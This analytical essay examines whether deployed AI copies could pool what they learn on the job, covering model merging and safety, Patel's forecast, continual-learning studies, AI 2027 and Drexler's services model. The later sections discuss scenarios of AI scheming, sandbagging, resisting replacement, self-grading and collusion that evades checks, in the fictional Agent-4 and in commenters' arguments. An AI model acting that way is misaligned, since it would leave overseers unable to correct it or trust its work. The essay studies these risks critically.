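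None of these experiments comes close to merging thousands of specialists. A developer with thousands of copies would probably group them into a few branches by job and train each branch on its copies' combined logs. Pooled learning would also require repeated merging, with each merged model becoming the starting point for new specialists. Yadav, Tam and colleagues tried one such step with a small language model, merging specialists in seven tasks and training the result on an eighth. In two of three tests, this worked better than training the original model on the eighth task (80.1% against 66.4%, and 88.0% against 81.8%), and in the third, slightly worse (54.9% against 56.3%). One step does not show whether losses would build up over hundreds of cycles.

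### Safety after a merge

Merging can also spread an unsafe contributor's behaviour to the merged model. *Model merging and safety alignment* (Hammoud, Michieli and colleagues, 2024) found that popular merging methods pass on misalignment (behaviour that conflicts with the developer's safety aims) along with expertise. *AlignMerge* (2025) cites that paper for a stronger claim, that a merged model can be highly misaligned even when every contributor is safe.

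Merging safe models does not always have this effect. *A Single Suffix to Break Them All* (2026) merged five specialists in all ten pairs, and the merged models still refused almost all plainly harmful requests. *When Skills Meet Safety* (2026) argues that counting such refusals is the wrong way to measure lost safety, because real attackers adapt their requests to avoid refusal. A merged model could refuse plainly harmful requests and still be easier to trick than the models it was made from.

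Refusing is also only one part of safety. In *Asymmetric Collapse in Model Merging*, Choudhary, Fonseca and colleagues (2026) merged two safety specialists based on a model with one billion weights. One had learned to rate medical requests on a four-level scale of harmfulness, and the other to refuse harmful requests disguised to get past a model's safeguards. The table shows how often each model gave the right rating, refused a disguised request, and answered a harmless one.

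| Model | Correct ratings | Disguised requests refused | Harmless requests answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rating specialist | 77.0% | 0.8% | 100% |
| Refusal specialist | 0.8% | 88.0% | 73.8% |
| Plain average | 12.7% | 81.1% | 81.0% |
| TIES merge | 0.6% | 82.2% | 74.3% |

The merged models kept most of the refusal training but almost none of the ability to rate requests. Random guesses among four levels would be right about 25% of the time, so the very low scores suggest the models often gave no rating. They may have kept some ability to recognise harm without showing it in the required form.

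The two specialists' weight changes were almost perpendicular, so they did not broadly oppose each other. But the refusal specialist had trained on about 29 times as many examples, and its changes were four to five times as large in each layer. Where the two specialists moved a weight in opposite directions, the merge kept the refusal specialist's direction 73.5% of the time.

Choudhary and colleagues then retrained the refusal specialist on as many examples as the rating specialist had. With three of the four merging methods, correct ratings still did not exceed 10.5%. The fourth, a variant of TIES that first deletes some changes at random and enlarges the rest, raised them to 20.0%, but refusals fell to 29.2%. This suggests the size of the changes matters, although the retrained refusal specialist was also weaker on its own. The experiment used one small model and gave both specialists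 equal weight, so other settings might preserve both abilities better.

Merging can also restore some of the safety that a model loses while learning a new task. *Safeguard Fine-Tuned LLMs Through Pre- and Post-Tuning Model Merging* (2025) merged the weights of such models with their weights from before that training, which reduced the loss of safety and improved performance on the task. But the older weights must already contain the safety training. *Navigating the Alignment-Calibration Trade-off* (2025) merged instruction-trained models with their base models, and the merged models' safety scores on a toxicity test fell to about the base models' level.

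### The merge rule decides which lessons survive

The same specialists can produce opposite results under different merging rules. The next table shows how ten specialists' changes to one weight combine under plain averaging and under TIES, with changes smaller than 0.2 trimmed and a scale factor of 1.

| Changes by ten specialists | Average | TIES |
|---|---|---|
| One changes it by +0.8, nine leave it alone | +0.08 | +0.8 |
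| Six change it by +0.3, four by −0.6 | −0.06 | −0.6 |
| All ten change it by +0.05 | +0.05 | 0 |

Averaging shrinks a change made by only one of the ten specialists to a tenth of its size, while TIES keeps it at full strength, whether it is a useful skill or a bad habit. In the second row, TIES keeps the larger changes from four specialists and discards the smaller ones from the other six. In the last row, it removes a small change that all ten share, the kind that is preserved when Gboard averages updates from many phones.

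*Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026) recommends TIES for merging models trained on possibly conflicting values, because it keeps the dominant signal in each weight. But that signal is the one with the largest total change, which may not come from the safest specialist or the one most users would prefer. A specialist with more training data can gain influence because its changes are larger. The developer can adjust how much influence specialists have by training some for less time, rescaling their changes or altering how much TIES trims.

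A developer can also merge in the weight changes from separate safety training. *Combining Domain and Alignment Vectors Provides Better Knowledge-Safety Trade-offs in LLMs* (2025) merged these with the weight changes from specialist training in medicine and finance. The merged models were substantially safer and lost little or none of their specialist skill. With this method, the developer can choose how much of the safety change to add.

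The merged model's character is therefore partly the developer's choice, even if the specialists learned all their lessons from users. The developer's control is limited because nobody inspects billions of weights one by one, and the same merge setting can preserve a skill in one job and a bad habit in another. *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* also warns that a merged model may be safer in some of its skills than in others. An overall safety score could hide this, so the developer would have to test the model's safety separately in contracts, accounts and every other job it has learned.

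## The forecast that deployed copies will learn every job

The merging experiments combined at most eleven specialists, each trained on a set task. The podcast host Dwarkesh Patel forecasts that copies of one model will work throughout the economy, learn each job by doing it, and combine what they learn. Researchers have begun to test parts of this forecast, mostly with one learner at a time.

### Where the forecast comes from

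The idea starts from a difference between brains and digital computers. In the abstract of his talk *Will Digital Intelligence Replace Biological Intelligence* (2023), Geoffrey Hinton considers computers that exploit the quirks of their own hardware. What such a computer has learned is lost when its hardware fails, unless a newer one learns to mimic its outputs, which is slow. Digital computers can run exactly the same model on many machines, so thousands of identical copies can train on different data and share what they learn by averaging. In another version of the abstract, quoted by Claremont McKenna College, Hinton says this is why chatbots can learn thousands of times more than any one person.

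Hinton's point already applies to ordinary training, where a developer splits a collection of text among many machines. Patel (June 2025) applied it to deployed copies in *Why I don't think AGI is right around the corner*. He argues that language models are less useful than their test scores suggest because they don't improve with practice. He compares prompting a model to teaching the saxophone by sending each student away after one mistake and giving the next student written notes about it.

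Patel argues that if models could learn on the job, they would have an advantage no human worker has, because they could combine the lessons of all their copies. Then "one AI is basically learning how to do every single job in the world." Such a model might soon be a superintelligence in effect, even if nobody improved its algorithms further. He calls this a "broadly deployed intelligence explosion", to distinguish it from one in which AI systems write the software for smarter successors.

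Patel gives even odds that by 2032 AI will learn any white-collar job as easily and quickly as a human does. His example is an AI video editor that, after six months, understands his preferences and audience as well as a human editor would. Daniel Kokotajlo, who expects AI to speed up AI research itself, replied that he gave even odds of this happening by the end of 2028.

Patel's *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)* adds a mechanism, which he credits to a conversation with Beren Millidge. Agents would do jobs and bring their lessons back to a "hive mind" model, which would distill them in batches. Each agent could be specialised, with a general core of reasoning ability plus the knowledge its job requires. In Hinton's picture, by contrast, the copies are identical and can average what they learn.

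Patel is also more cautious about speed in the December essay. He expects continual learning to improve gradually, as learning from examples in the context did after GPT-3, and thinks it may take another five to ten years to reach human level. He expects models to earn hundreds of billions of dollars a year by 2030, but not to have automated all knowledge work.

### What Sutskever agreed to

In November 2025, between the two essays, Patel put the idea to Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who now runs Safe Superintelligence. In the interview, *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*, Sutskever said that people rely on continual learning and that a superintelligence might too. He imagined releasing something like a brilliant 15-year-old who knows little but is eager to learn to be a programmer or a doctor.

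Patel restated this as a mind that can learn to do every job, rather than one that already knows how, and Sutskever answered "Yes." Patel added that such a mind would join organisations the way a human worker does, and Sutskever said "Exactly."

Patel then described copies learning all jobs at once and combining their lessons, called this "explicitly your vision", and asked whether Sutskever expected an intelligence explosion from broad deployment. Sutskever talked about economic growth instead. He thought rapid growth was likely but found its speed hard to predict, because efficient workers would be entering a very large world whose parts move at different speeds, and regulation might hold them back.

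Sutskever agreed with the idea of a learner that goes out to learn jobs, and he expects fast growth. Patel proposed the amalgamation and the explosion, which Sutskever neither endorsed nor rejected. Sutskever also doubts that current methods will produce such a learner. He expects them to improve for a while and then "peter out", because models generalise much worse than people do.

### The argument in premises

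Patel's forecast depends on four premises:

1. Copies can learn a job by doing it, about as well as a person can.
2. A central model can combine the copies' lessons, and many copies supply many more useful lessons than a few do.
3. Lessons from one workplace are useful in others, and the developer is allowed to use them.
4. A model with all these lessons would in effect be superintelligent, and its progress would feed on itself.

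The first claim could be true without the others. A copy that learned one firm's accounts perfectly would be a good bookkeeper, but the other copies would learn nothing from it if its lessons stayed at that firm.

### Learning from work as it arrives

Real work seldom allows practice runs. A copy can't file the same tax return 16 times and compare the results. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026), short for "continual learning as a service", describes a system for settings where the model gets one attempt at each task. Software that already uses a chat model can connect to the system with one changed line of code.

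The system stores each attempt with its score, while a second process repeatedly trains an adapter on random batches from the store and loads it straight into the running model. *CLaaS* has few attempts to learn from, so it reuses each one for up to 50 updates, whereas Cursor tries to use only fresh data. It reweights old attempts to account for changes in the model since they were made. With one of the training methods, results improved as attempts stayed in the store longer, up to 25 updates, but training became unstable at 50.

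In the test, a model with eight billion weights (the defender) had to follow complicated rules while another model (the attacker) tried to persuade it to break them. The attacker changed its approach as the defender improved. The defender trained on 100 scenarios in five groups of 20, one group at a time. The table shows how often it followed the rules in groups it had not yet trained on, how far its scores on earlier groups fell from their best, and its score on all groups after training.

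| Method | Groups not yet reached | Forgetting | All groups at the end |
|---|---|---|---|
| No learning | – | – | 27.2% |
| Earlier examples in the context | 28.3% | 8.9 points | 24.1% |
| Reinforcement learning (PPO) | 37.6% | 5.4 points | 49.0% |
| Self-distillation | 61.2% | 4.2 points | 75.2% |

Self-distillation here trains the model towards the answers it would give if given the feedback on its attempt. The result shows that a small model can learn something lasting from 100 single attempts. For Patel's forecast, the scores on groups of scenarios the model had not yet reached matter more than the final scores, which include scenarios it had trained on. But the test covered one narrow skill with an automatic grader, and it used a single stream of experience, so it did not involve pooling.

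Fallah and colleagues also mention *OpenClaw-RL* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a framework that learns from users' conversations with agents on the OpenClaw platform. These conversations are closer to the kind of data that deployed copies would supply.

Mirtaheri and colleagues published a comparison in November 2026 that gives nearly the opposite ranking. Replaying earlier attempts in the context raised the success rate to 49.4%, compared with 37.0% for reinforcement learning alone. Self-distillation alone reached 27.1%, slightly less than no learning. The tasks probably explain much of the disagreement. Mirtaheri and colleagues had their agents work repeatedly in the same code repository or database, where a record of what worked last time saves a lot of searching. Old examples may be of little use against an attacker that keeps changing its approach.

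Their experiment was also easier in one respect, because the agents could compare 16 parallel attempts in every round. Replay also had a drawback on database tasks, where agents that could see old attempts increasingly submitted an answer without first running a query to check it. Adding reinforcement learning restored much of the checking. This suggests that the context could hold facts about a workplace while the weights hold working habits.

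### Learning with frozen weights

If copies can learn a job well enough from notes, developers may have less reason to change the weights. *When Memories Get Good* argues that context and memory can replace weight updates for most practical purposes. Harrington, Saxena and colleagues (2026) write in *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* that the field now largely treats continual learning as a problem of managing context.

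*Learning on the Job*, from July 2026, measured how much agents can learn from pooled experience. Its agents handled banking requests from a simulated customer and could search about 700 policy documents. Each agent tried each of 97 tasks four times. After each conversation, the agent added a short rule to a shared memory, in the form "when this happens, do that". In one version the agent knew only whether it had succeeded, and in another it also saw the correct sequence of actions after a failure.

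Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned only from the verdicts, and 17.0% when it learned from corrections too. Claude Sonnet 5 rose from 24.8% to 39.7% with corrections. Each model also did better when it read the memory the other had built. Mistral reached 28.9% with Sonnet's memory, a larger gain than it got from its own.

These gains are weaker evidence of learning a job than they seem. The agents faced the same 97 situations four times, and the feedback was always correct. When an agent first attempted one of the later tasks, the memory already held lessons from most of the earlier ones, yet first attempts went no better than without memory. The tasks were largely independent, so the memory helped mainly when a situation came up again. The Memory Company, which ran the study, sells the memory system it tested.

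*Continual Learning Exam* (2026) comes closer to a job. Each of its 120 tasks, drawn from 89 professional roles, has five assignments that build on one another, and an agent must pass one to reach the next. The models' weights stayed frozen, but the agents could keep notes and skills. The best system, Claude Code with Opus 5, passed 47.7% of the assignments and completed all five in 23.3% of tasks, even with feedback and a second try after each failure. An agent could fail because it lacked the ability or because it didn't learn, so these scores don't measure learning alone.

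Patel objects to notes because a summary loses what is hard to put into words. He reports that he and a coding agent would work out an optimisation together, and the agent would later undo it because its summary of the session left out the reason for it. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* adds that reading notes probably lets a model recombine ideas it already has, whereas changing its weights could let it form new ones. If notes turned out to be enough, copies could still pool their lessons, but the learning would happen in the memory and the weights would stay the same.

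### Whether the weights can keep taking lessons

Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that language models can keep learning without limit. The forecast depends on something close to that, because a model learning every job would have to keep learning for decades without losing what it learned earlier.

*Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026) describes the question as undecided. The study trained invented facts into small models, then tracked each fact through 20 to 100 later additions. Training on a bare statement mostly taught a model to recite the fact. When the training data restated the fact in varied ways, the gap between reciting it and using it shrank from 27.4 to 5.4 percentage points. So how a developer writes up a lesson affects what the model can do with it, and raw work logs may be poor training data.

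An experienced accountant knows far more than a hundred facts. New designs may do better. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes two from Google, Titans and Hope, in which parts of the network update themselves as the model reads. The largest Titans model built from scratch had 760 million weights, and the largest Hope model had 1.3 billion. It is unknown whether either design would work at the size of a commercial model.

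Ryan Greenblatt is more optimistic in a comment on Patel's June essay at Dwarkesh Podcast (2025). Patel thinks reinforcement learning is too rigid to resemble human learning. Greenblatt replies that people also learn largely by noticing that something went well or badly and adjusting. Models are worse at judging their own work and learn less from each experience, but he thinks both differences are a matter of degree. The *CLaaS* result gives this view some support, at least where a grader can tell success from failure.

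### How much each extra copy adds

Even if the weights can hold every lesson, adding more copies may not yield many new lessons. In his December essay, Patel expects the first thousand AI consultants to learn a great deal, the next thousand less, and the millionth perhaps nothing important that the others missed.

Suppose one copy in 1,000 meets a certain situation during an update cycle. If the copies' experiences are independent, the chance that at least one of n copies meets it is

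P = 1 − (1 − 1/1,000)ⁿ.

This is 63% with 1,000 copies, 86% with 2,000, and 99.3% with 5,000. Adding more copies beyond that makes little difference for this lesson.

However, meeting a situation once may not be enough to learn from it. User feedback is noisy, and averaging across copies can easily erase a change that only one copy's record supports. If training needs ten examples, 1,000 copies will almost never supply them in one cycle. With 10,000 copies the chance is about 54%, and with 20,000 it is over 99%. Adding copies still brings diminishing returns, but only once there are many more of them. The developer could also save records from several cycles until it had enough.

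More copies can also find rarer lessons. Patel suggests that total learning might follow a power law in the number of copies. In a simple model of how this could happen, lessons fall into classes by how often they come up. One copy in ten meets any given lesson in the first class, one in a hundred in the second, and so on. If each class contains twice as many lessons as the one before, ten times as many copies will find about twice as many lessons. The number of lessons found then grows roughly as n^0.3, where n is the number of copies.

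Their value grows even more slowly. A lesson that comes up a tenth as often helps a tenth as many copies, so in this model each class is worth a fifth as much as the one before, and the most common class provides 80% of the total value. The model assumes that every lesson matters equally when it comes up. If rare situations are much more serious, such as a failing dam or an unusual drug reaction, a very large number of copies would be worth more than this estimate.

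### Skills that belong to one firm

Much of what a copy learns in one workplace may be useless in another. Patel himself stresses how much of any job depends on the particular company. He describes a biologist who must decide whether a dot on a slide is a macrophage, a type of immune cell, or only looks like one. The answer depends on how her lab prepares its slides, so a copy that learned the skill there might do worse in a lab that prepares them differently.

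One reply is that adapting to a new workplace is itself a skill that copies could share. A model whose copies have joined a thousand labs might learn to ask early how each lab prepares its slides. Patel also expects new copies to start with an advantage over human recruits, because they could read a company's messages and files in minutes and acquire the skills of the AI workers already there.

The developer could also store local lessons locally. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* suggests that companies might pay for their own continually updated versions of a model, trained on their code and documents. This would probably cost more to run, because a server works most efficiently when many users share the same weights. The post therefore predicts that the first products will share updates among many customers. If each firm had its own version, there would be thousands of persistent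 learners with a common ancestor, and Patel's single model would receive only the lessons those firms passed back.

### Lessons the developer may not use

A customer's contract may bar the developer from training on its data. A law firm's copy could still learn within the firm, but what it learned could not be shared with other customers' copies. Customers such as banks, hospitals and law firms have the most reason to insist on this restriction, and they also do some of the most specialised work.

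If such clauses were spread evenly over all customers, more copies could make up for them. When only a tenth of 5,000 copies are allowed to contribute, the chance of catching the one-in-1,000 situation falls from 99.3% to 39%, and running 50,000 copies with the same restriction would restore it. But if every hospital refuses, adding copies in other industries won't help. The model would have to learn hospital work from public or purchased material, or from staff the developer pays to demonstrate it.

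Federated averaging with a privacy limit can hide what any one customer contributed, but the customer's data still changes the weights, and a contract may forbid that too. The developer could offer a lower price in return for permission. A customer might accept if it valued what the model would learn from other customers more than it feared helping competitors that use the same model.

### From many skills to an explosion

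A model that combined the lessons of every job would know more than any person. Patel concludes that it would in effect be superintelligent, which is plausible given the breadth of its knowledge. It is less clear that the model would have expert depth, because learning from ordinary work in each field might make it competent in all of them without making it outstanding in any. It could still solve problems that need several kinds of expertise at once, which teams of people now handle slowly.

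Greenblatt accepts the conclusion but questions the speed, because learning efficiently may take a lot of computation. He estimates that a human brain performs about 3 × 10²³ operations in a lifetime, and in mid-2025 he expected training runs to reach 10²⁷ soon. One such run would perform as many operations as a brain does in more than 3,000 lifetimes. He argues that if a model could learn as efficiently as the best humans with no more computation than a brain uses, developers could already build vastly superhuman systems. So either models will learn less from each experience, or each experience will take much more computation. If each experience took a thousand times more computation than it takes a brain, the same run would cover only about three lifetimes of learning.

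Pooling reduces this cost for lessons that many copies share, because the developer only has to train them in once. It doesn't help with local lessons, which each firm's version would have to learn separately. Greenblatt also thinks that training on more data than any human sees could make up for poor efficiency, and that AI systems will probably automate AI research before they match the best humans at learning on the job.

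An explosion also needs a loop in which better language models get more work and the extra work improves them further. In the model above, ten times as many copies find twice as many lessons. To keep the loop from weakening, twice as many lessons would have to make customers want ten times as many copies. That could happen when a language model crosses a threshold, such as going from needing constant supervision to working alone. Otherwise, each round would add less than the one before.

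Customers might also adopt such a model at very different speeds. In his December essay, Patel quotes Byrnes's argument that adoption could be rapid because skilled immigrants quickly find a place in the economy, and an AI with the same abilities could too. Sutskever's point about a large and uneven world is a reason to expect slower adoption. An AI bookkeeper could start work tomorrow, but one that had learned to run building sites could work only as fast as the buildings went up.

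### Rivals who copy the method

In his June essay, Patel writes of "one AI", but in his December essay he gives reasons to expect several. He thinks the first company to make progress on continual learning will release an early, limited version, and that rivals will learn the method through hired staff, rumours or examination of the product, and soon match it. He notes that earlier advantages that should have been self-reinforcing, such as having more chat users, did little to reduce competition between AI companies.

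A rival can copy the leader's method faster than it can collect the same experience. But each added copy teaches less than the one before, which limits the leader and helps the rival catch up. A rival with 5,000 copies would meet 99.3% of the situations that one copy in 1,000 meets, so a leader with a million copies could meet few more of them. The leader would stay ahead mainly on rare lessons, and on jobs where its customers had agreed to share data and the rival's had not. Sutskever expects several very powerful AIs to appear at roughly the same time. The economy might then contain a handful of pooled learners, each with its own weights and history, competing for the same customers.

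### The prediction for 2026

In December 2025, Patel predicted that AI laboratories would probably release something in 2026 that they called continual learning, and that it would be real progress. Two people at Anthropic were more confident. According to Transformer, chief executive Dario Amodei suggested the problem might be easier than it seems, and researcher Sholto Douglas predicted it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026.

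In March 2026, Cursor said it was retraining Composer every five hours. This fits the substance of Patel's prediction because the lessons of many users go into shared weights, but Cursor called it "real-time RL" and was not one of the large laboratories he had in mind. *CLaaS* has the predicted name and changes the weights, but it is a research prototype. It is unclear whether a large laboratory had released a product under that name by December 2026.

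"Continual learning" has more than one definition, so the label alone would not show what a product does. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative reserves the term for systems whose weights change, and does not count a chatbot that looks up earlier conversations. Others, including *Continual Learning Exam*, also count lasting changes to an agent's notes and skills. By this wider definition, coding agents that keep such notes were already learning continually when Patel wrote. A better memory would then count as progress, even though it would not pool anything in the weights.

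Douglas's prediction looks harder to fulfill. In October 2026, *Continual Learning Exam* described agents such as Codex and Claude Cowork as relying on fixed routines for memory and skills. The best system it tested, with its weights frozen, failed to finish more than three-quarters of the tasks.

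## AI 2027 and Drexler on what pooled copies become

Patel says little in his forecast about what a model would be like once it had learned every job from its copies. Two detailed accounts of pooled learning suggest opposite answers. In *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues (2025) imagine a company that keeps retraining its model until the copies act as one organisation, with aims the company never chose. In *Reframing Superintelligence*, a report for Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, Drexler (2019) describes a developer that learns centrally from the experience of perhaps millions of agents and ends up with a better set of tools.

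### From Agent-2 to Agent-4

In January 2027, OpenBrain, the fictional company in *AI 2027*, begins updating the weights of its model Agent-2 every day, using data that the previous day's version generated. OpenBrain doesn't release Agent-2 to the public, so the copies learn mostly from games, coding problems and research tasks, and hardly at all from customers' work. By March, three data centres full of Agent-2 copies produce training data, and two more update the weights.

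The next model, Agent-3, can reason and remember in vectors (long lists of numbers) instead of words. A fragment of text from a vocabulary of 100,000 carries log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 bits of information, and a vector could carry over 1,000 times as much. Copies that do the same kind of job can share a memory bank of these vectors, which people can't easily read. OpenBrain also improves the model by repeating

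θ_{r+1} = Distill(Amp(θ_r)).

Amp means using a lot of computing power to run the current model, for instance by having many copies work in parallel and keeping only the best answers. Distill means training a new model to reach those answers directly. OpenBrain then trains Agent-3 for teamwork by giving a thousand copies a research problem, some computing power and a joint score that is higher for more impressive results. Agent-3 learns to do what looks good to OpenBrain, but it doesn't plot against the company.

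Agent-4 starts as a copy of Agent-3 and trains in simulated corporations made up of its own copies. Copies of both models grade its work and conduct, and the grades feed back into training. Agent-4 develops drives, such as to write working code, and less obvious ones, such as to gain knowledge and power, because these keep helping it succeed. By September 2027, 300,000 copies are running at about 50 times human speed. OpenBrain's staff now say "Agent-4 thinks" when they mean the whole group.

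In this story, no single copy minds being shut down, since that happens constantly during research, but the group and its larger divisions do try to survive and gain influence. *AI 2027* compares this with human organisations, which protect themselves because survival helps them achieve their other goals and because those that don't tend to lose out to rivals. Agent-4 secretly holds back research that would expose or replace it, and plans to make its successor serve Agent-4's aims. OpenBrain becomes suspicious when adding random noise to the copies *improves* their work on some safety problems, as if they had been putting effort into doing it badly.

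Training copies on a joint score could produce a group that protects itself even though its members don't protect themselves. Suppose teams succeed 60% of the time when copies write handover notes before they stop, and 50% of the time when they don't. A note can't help the copy that wrote it. But if every copy on the team scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, writing notes raises the average score by 0.1, so training strengthens the habit in the shared weights. With enough habits like this, a project would survive the loss of any copy, although no copy was trying to survive. Agent-4 in AI 2027 goes much further by working out how to keep OpenBrain from discovering its goals.

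### What pooled learning contributes to the story

Three ingredients are at work in the scenario, and only one of them is pooled learning.

| Step in *AI 2027* | Pooled learning | Training for research success | Communication between copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent-2 improves daily | Essential | Determines what it learns | Not needed |
| Agent-3 works in large teams | Gives every copy the skill | Rewards teamwork through a joint score | Essential |
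| Agent-4 acquires drives for knowledge and power | Gives every copy the same drives | Main cause | Not needed |
| The group protects itself | Carries habits into later versions | May reward such habits | Essential |
| Agent-4 shapes its successor | Not needed | Gives it the skill and the role | Helps copies keep to a plan |

AI 2027 suggests that shared weights are not enough to make a collective. All copies of Agent-2 run on the same weights and learn from each other's data every day, yet large organisations built from them don't work very well. Teamwork comes with Agent-3, after copies are scored jointly. Cursor's cycle pools learning, but it scores users' sessions rather than joint work, and its copies have no need to talk to each other. Copies with frozen weights could coordinate through messages without learning anything lasting.

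Shared weights make the copies alike. In an interview with the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez, Daniel Kokotajlo imagined one to five companies, each running a million copies of one to three top models. He counted all these copies as about ten minds, whose values would direct nearly everything. By that count, a million copies of one model add labour but no independent judgment, so an unwanted value in the weights would matter far more than the same value in one employee.

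### A collective that plans its own lessons

Most of the learning in the scenario happens inside OpenBrain. In comments under Patel's essays, Kokotajlo connects the scenario more closely to learning on the job. Replying to the June essay at Dwarkesh Podcast, he described developers adding another round of fine-tuning every week, and eventually every day, with a growing share of the data coming from real work. He called this a "janky" solution that would be replaced by something more elegant later in 2027, once AI systems had sped up AI research. In his later comment on *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, he still expected roughly this sequence but thought it would take longer.

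In his December comment, Kokotajlo also answers Patel's complaint that models learn slowly. He suggests looking at the collective of copies instead of the single agent. The copies might study records of their own work, talk to customers, and conclude that some missing skill is holding them back. They could then build practice environments for that skill, train on them and update the weights, which would otherwise take thousands of engineers. Each skill might still take 1,000 times as much experience as a person needs, but tens of thousands of copies would be gathering it in parallel.

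For a skill that takes a person one year, 20,000 copies would collect the necessary 1,000 years of experience in about 18 days, but they would need 20,000 places to practise. With only 500 places, they would take two years, twice as long as the person. Kokotajlo makes an exception for winning a war, because nobody can send 1,000 copies into 1,000 different wars. Running a central bank would be similar. So the argument is strongest for jobs that many people already do in much the same way.

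The larger change in this comment is that the copies decide what to learn. Kokotajlo's collective picks the next skill and writes the exercises, thereby defining what counts as having learned it, whereas Patel's consultants bring back whatever their jobs happened to teach them.

### Drexler's reasons for separating learning from acting

Drexler starts from nearly the same mechanism. His example is Tesla, which he says makes about 100,000 cars a year with self-driving hardware and improves their software centrally with data from the whole fleet. With N agents, a developer can gather the same amount of experience in 1/N of the time, and the training cost per agent is 1/N of the total. If the developer promptly corrects each new error, the chance that any particular agent runs into it is at most about 1/N. Human advice also becomes practical, because a correction that would be a nuisance to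 give to one agent can improve all of them.

Drexler argues that none of this requires a learner with aims in the world, partly because a system can act well without learning at the same time. An expert who lost the ability to form long-term memories could still solve hard problems. Likewise, a released model can stay fixed while a separate process produces the next version from its records. He prefers to call this "development", because "self-modification" suggests an agent that changes itself.

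Reward also has a narrower role than the word implies. The training process uses it to adjust the weights but doesn't benefit from a high score, and a trained agent keeps working without receiving any reward. Pooling further weakens the link between an agent and its reward, since a copy doesn't learn specifically from its own experience. The pooled data may even include actions that lowered one copy's reward, because they were useful for training the next version.

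The tasks are also limited in size. LessWrong's *AI Services (CAIS)* defines a service, in Drexler's sense, as a system that delivers bounded results using bounded resources in bounded time. Acquiring money or preventing its own shutdown doesn't help a system translate a sentence, however intelligent the system is. Drexler expects training for efficiency to remove such behavior because it wastes resources.

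Drexler grants that a whole system of services may tend to preserve itself. Because only useful software stays in use, what remains will look as though it had been trying to survive. He calls such tendencies tropisms and compares them with those of an economy or an ecosystem, which can grow and adapt without anything planning it. This is close to *AI 2027*, where self-preservation also belongs to the group rather than its members. But Agent-4 can find a new way to protect itself when OpenBrain blocks an old one, while a system with only tropisms gains a new way only if people or competition happen to select for it.

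### Who chooses the data, the reward and the release

Like AI 2027, Drexler expects people to automate nearly all of AI development. He thinks people can stop taking part in the research, so that they don't slow it down, and still guide it from outside by setting objectives and judging results, and monitor it for danger. He also expects many different AI systems to build, criticise and test each other's work.

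What matters more is whether the model in training controls its own training. An update cycle can be written as

θ_{r+1} = Train(θ_r, D, R), with release only if θ_{r+1} passes test T.

D is the selected data and R is the reward signal. The current weights always influence D to some extent, because the copies produce the experience it is selected from. In Drexler's arrangement, people or separate systems choose among the records, set R and run T. In AI 2027, Agent-4's copies help produce the data, grade the work and oversee the result.

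A developer could get from one arrangement to the other by reasonable steps. Take the bookkeeping copies that put doubtful items under "sundry expenses". The developer's staff can't read a million ledgers, so they have copies of the current model pick out the most instructive ones. The copies classify sundry entries as tidy work and keep them. Next, because human checkers are slow, the developer has copies grade the entries, and they give the habit good marks. Finally, it has copies write the release test, and they include no question about sundry expenses. The habit now persists through every update, even though no copy has tried to protect it. If the copies *did* have an aim of their own, they would also control most of the developer's means of removing it.

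Several checks together can miss far more bad habits when they are not independent. Suppose the data filter, the grader and the release test each miss a bad habit 20% of the time. If their mistakes are independent, all three miss it in 0.2³ = 0.8% of cases. If they run on the same weights and share blind spots, the figure could be close to 20%.

Drexler lists conditions that make collusion among AI systems easier, including a small number of actors, similar histories and objectives, repeated decisions that everyone can observe, and a plan that still works if some actors refuse to join. He thinks developers can avoid collusion by using many different systems with separate roles, fixed weights and no memory of earlier problems. Pooled copies of one model are similar by design, and a shared memory would also give them a common history. So his argument that collusion is fragile doesn't apply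 to a model that grades itself.

The developer could use another company's model or an old checkpoint as the grader. OpenBrain tries something like this with Agent-3, but Agent-3 can't follow Agent-4's reasoning. OpenBrain's human staff are even less able to check Agent-4, because they already need several days to check one day of Agent-3's work. Guidance from outside the loop avoids delay only if people can still tell good results from bad as fast as they arrive.

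A commenter under *1a3orn's Shortform* argues that if developers retrain a model by telling it to retrain itself, an open refusal has much the same effect as sabotage. Another commenter sees a clear difference, because an employee who openly refuses leaves the employer free to ask someone else, while one who lies or deliberately does bad work hides the problem. A developer has that alternative only if it has kept a way to run the training without the model. According to a further comment, this may be hard because the training systems will become more difficult for people to understand and better defended against insiders. The developer might need the model's active help to keep that option open.

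### Weak points in both accounts

*AI 2027* drew on about 25 tabletop exercises and comments from more than 100 people, but it still describes one possible future in great detail. In AXRP's *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026), Lifland, a co-author, acknowledges that vague predictions are more likely to come true than specific ones, though specific ones are easier to examine. The scenario labels its account of the models' inner workings as speculation and states that the story would be considerably more hopeful if AI systems kept reasoning in readable English.

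The comparison with human organisations is also weaker than it looks. A company resists closure partly because its employees want to keep their jobs, and Agent-4's copies have no such interest. Competition could produce the same resistance, but only if something eliminates the groups that don't protect themselves. Inside one company, that would probably have to be the training or the allocation of computing power, and people might still control both. A single joint score for a thousand copies also gives little indication of which copy's behaviour helped.

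*Updating Drexler's CAIS model* objects that Drexler's report neglected foundation models, large general models that developers adapt to many tasks. The report could give the impression that developers would train a separate model from scratch for each task in the economy. Drexler's later restatement, *Reframing Superintelligence LLMs 4 years*, extends the services idea to language models. One general model can provide many bounded services, but those services run on the same weights, which removes much of the variety that his argument about collusion depends on.

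Drexler's tasks may not stay bounded either. Someone who wants money has a reason to ask for as much as possible for as long as possible. Drexler himself imagines a system with full internet access that is trained to increase the balance of certain accounts. It might profit by betting against a company and then crashing a power grid. He also warns that coupled services could develop unintended agent-like behaviour. His report is therefore better evidence that a developer can separate learning from acting than that competing developers will do so.

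### How far copies had taken over by late 2026

By 2026, developers were already letting models do parts of the training work. At Cursor, AI systems created some of Composer's exercises and checked for cheating, but staff corrected the reward when live training produced bad habits. Fan and colleagues let a model rewrite its own weights, but they chose the problems it learned from. In both cases people still decided what counted as success, which is much closer to Drexler's arrangement than to Agent-4's.

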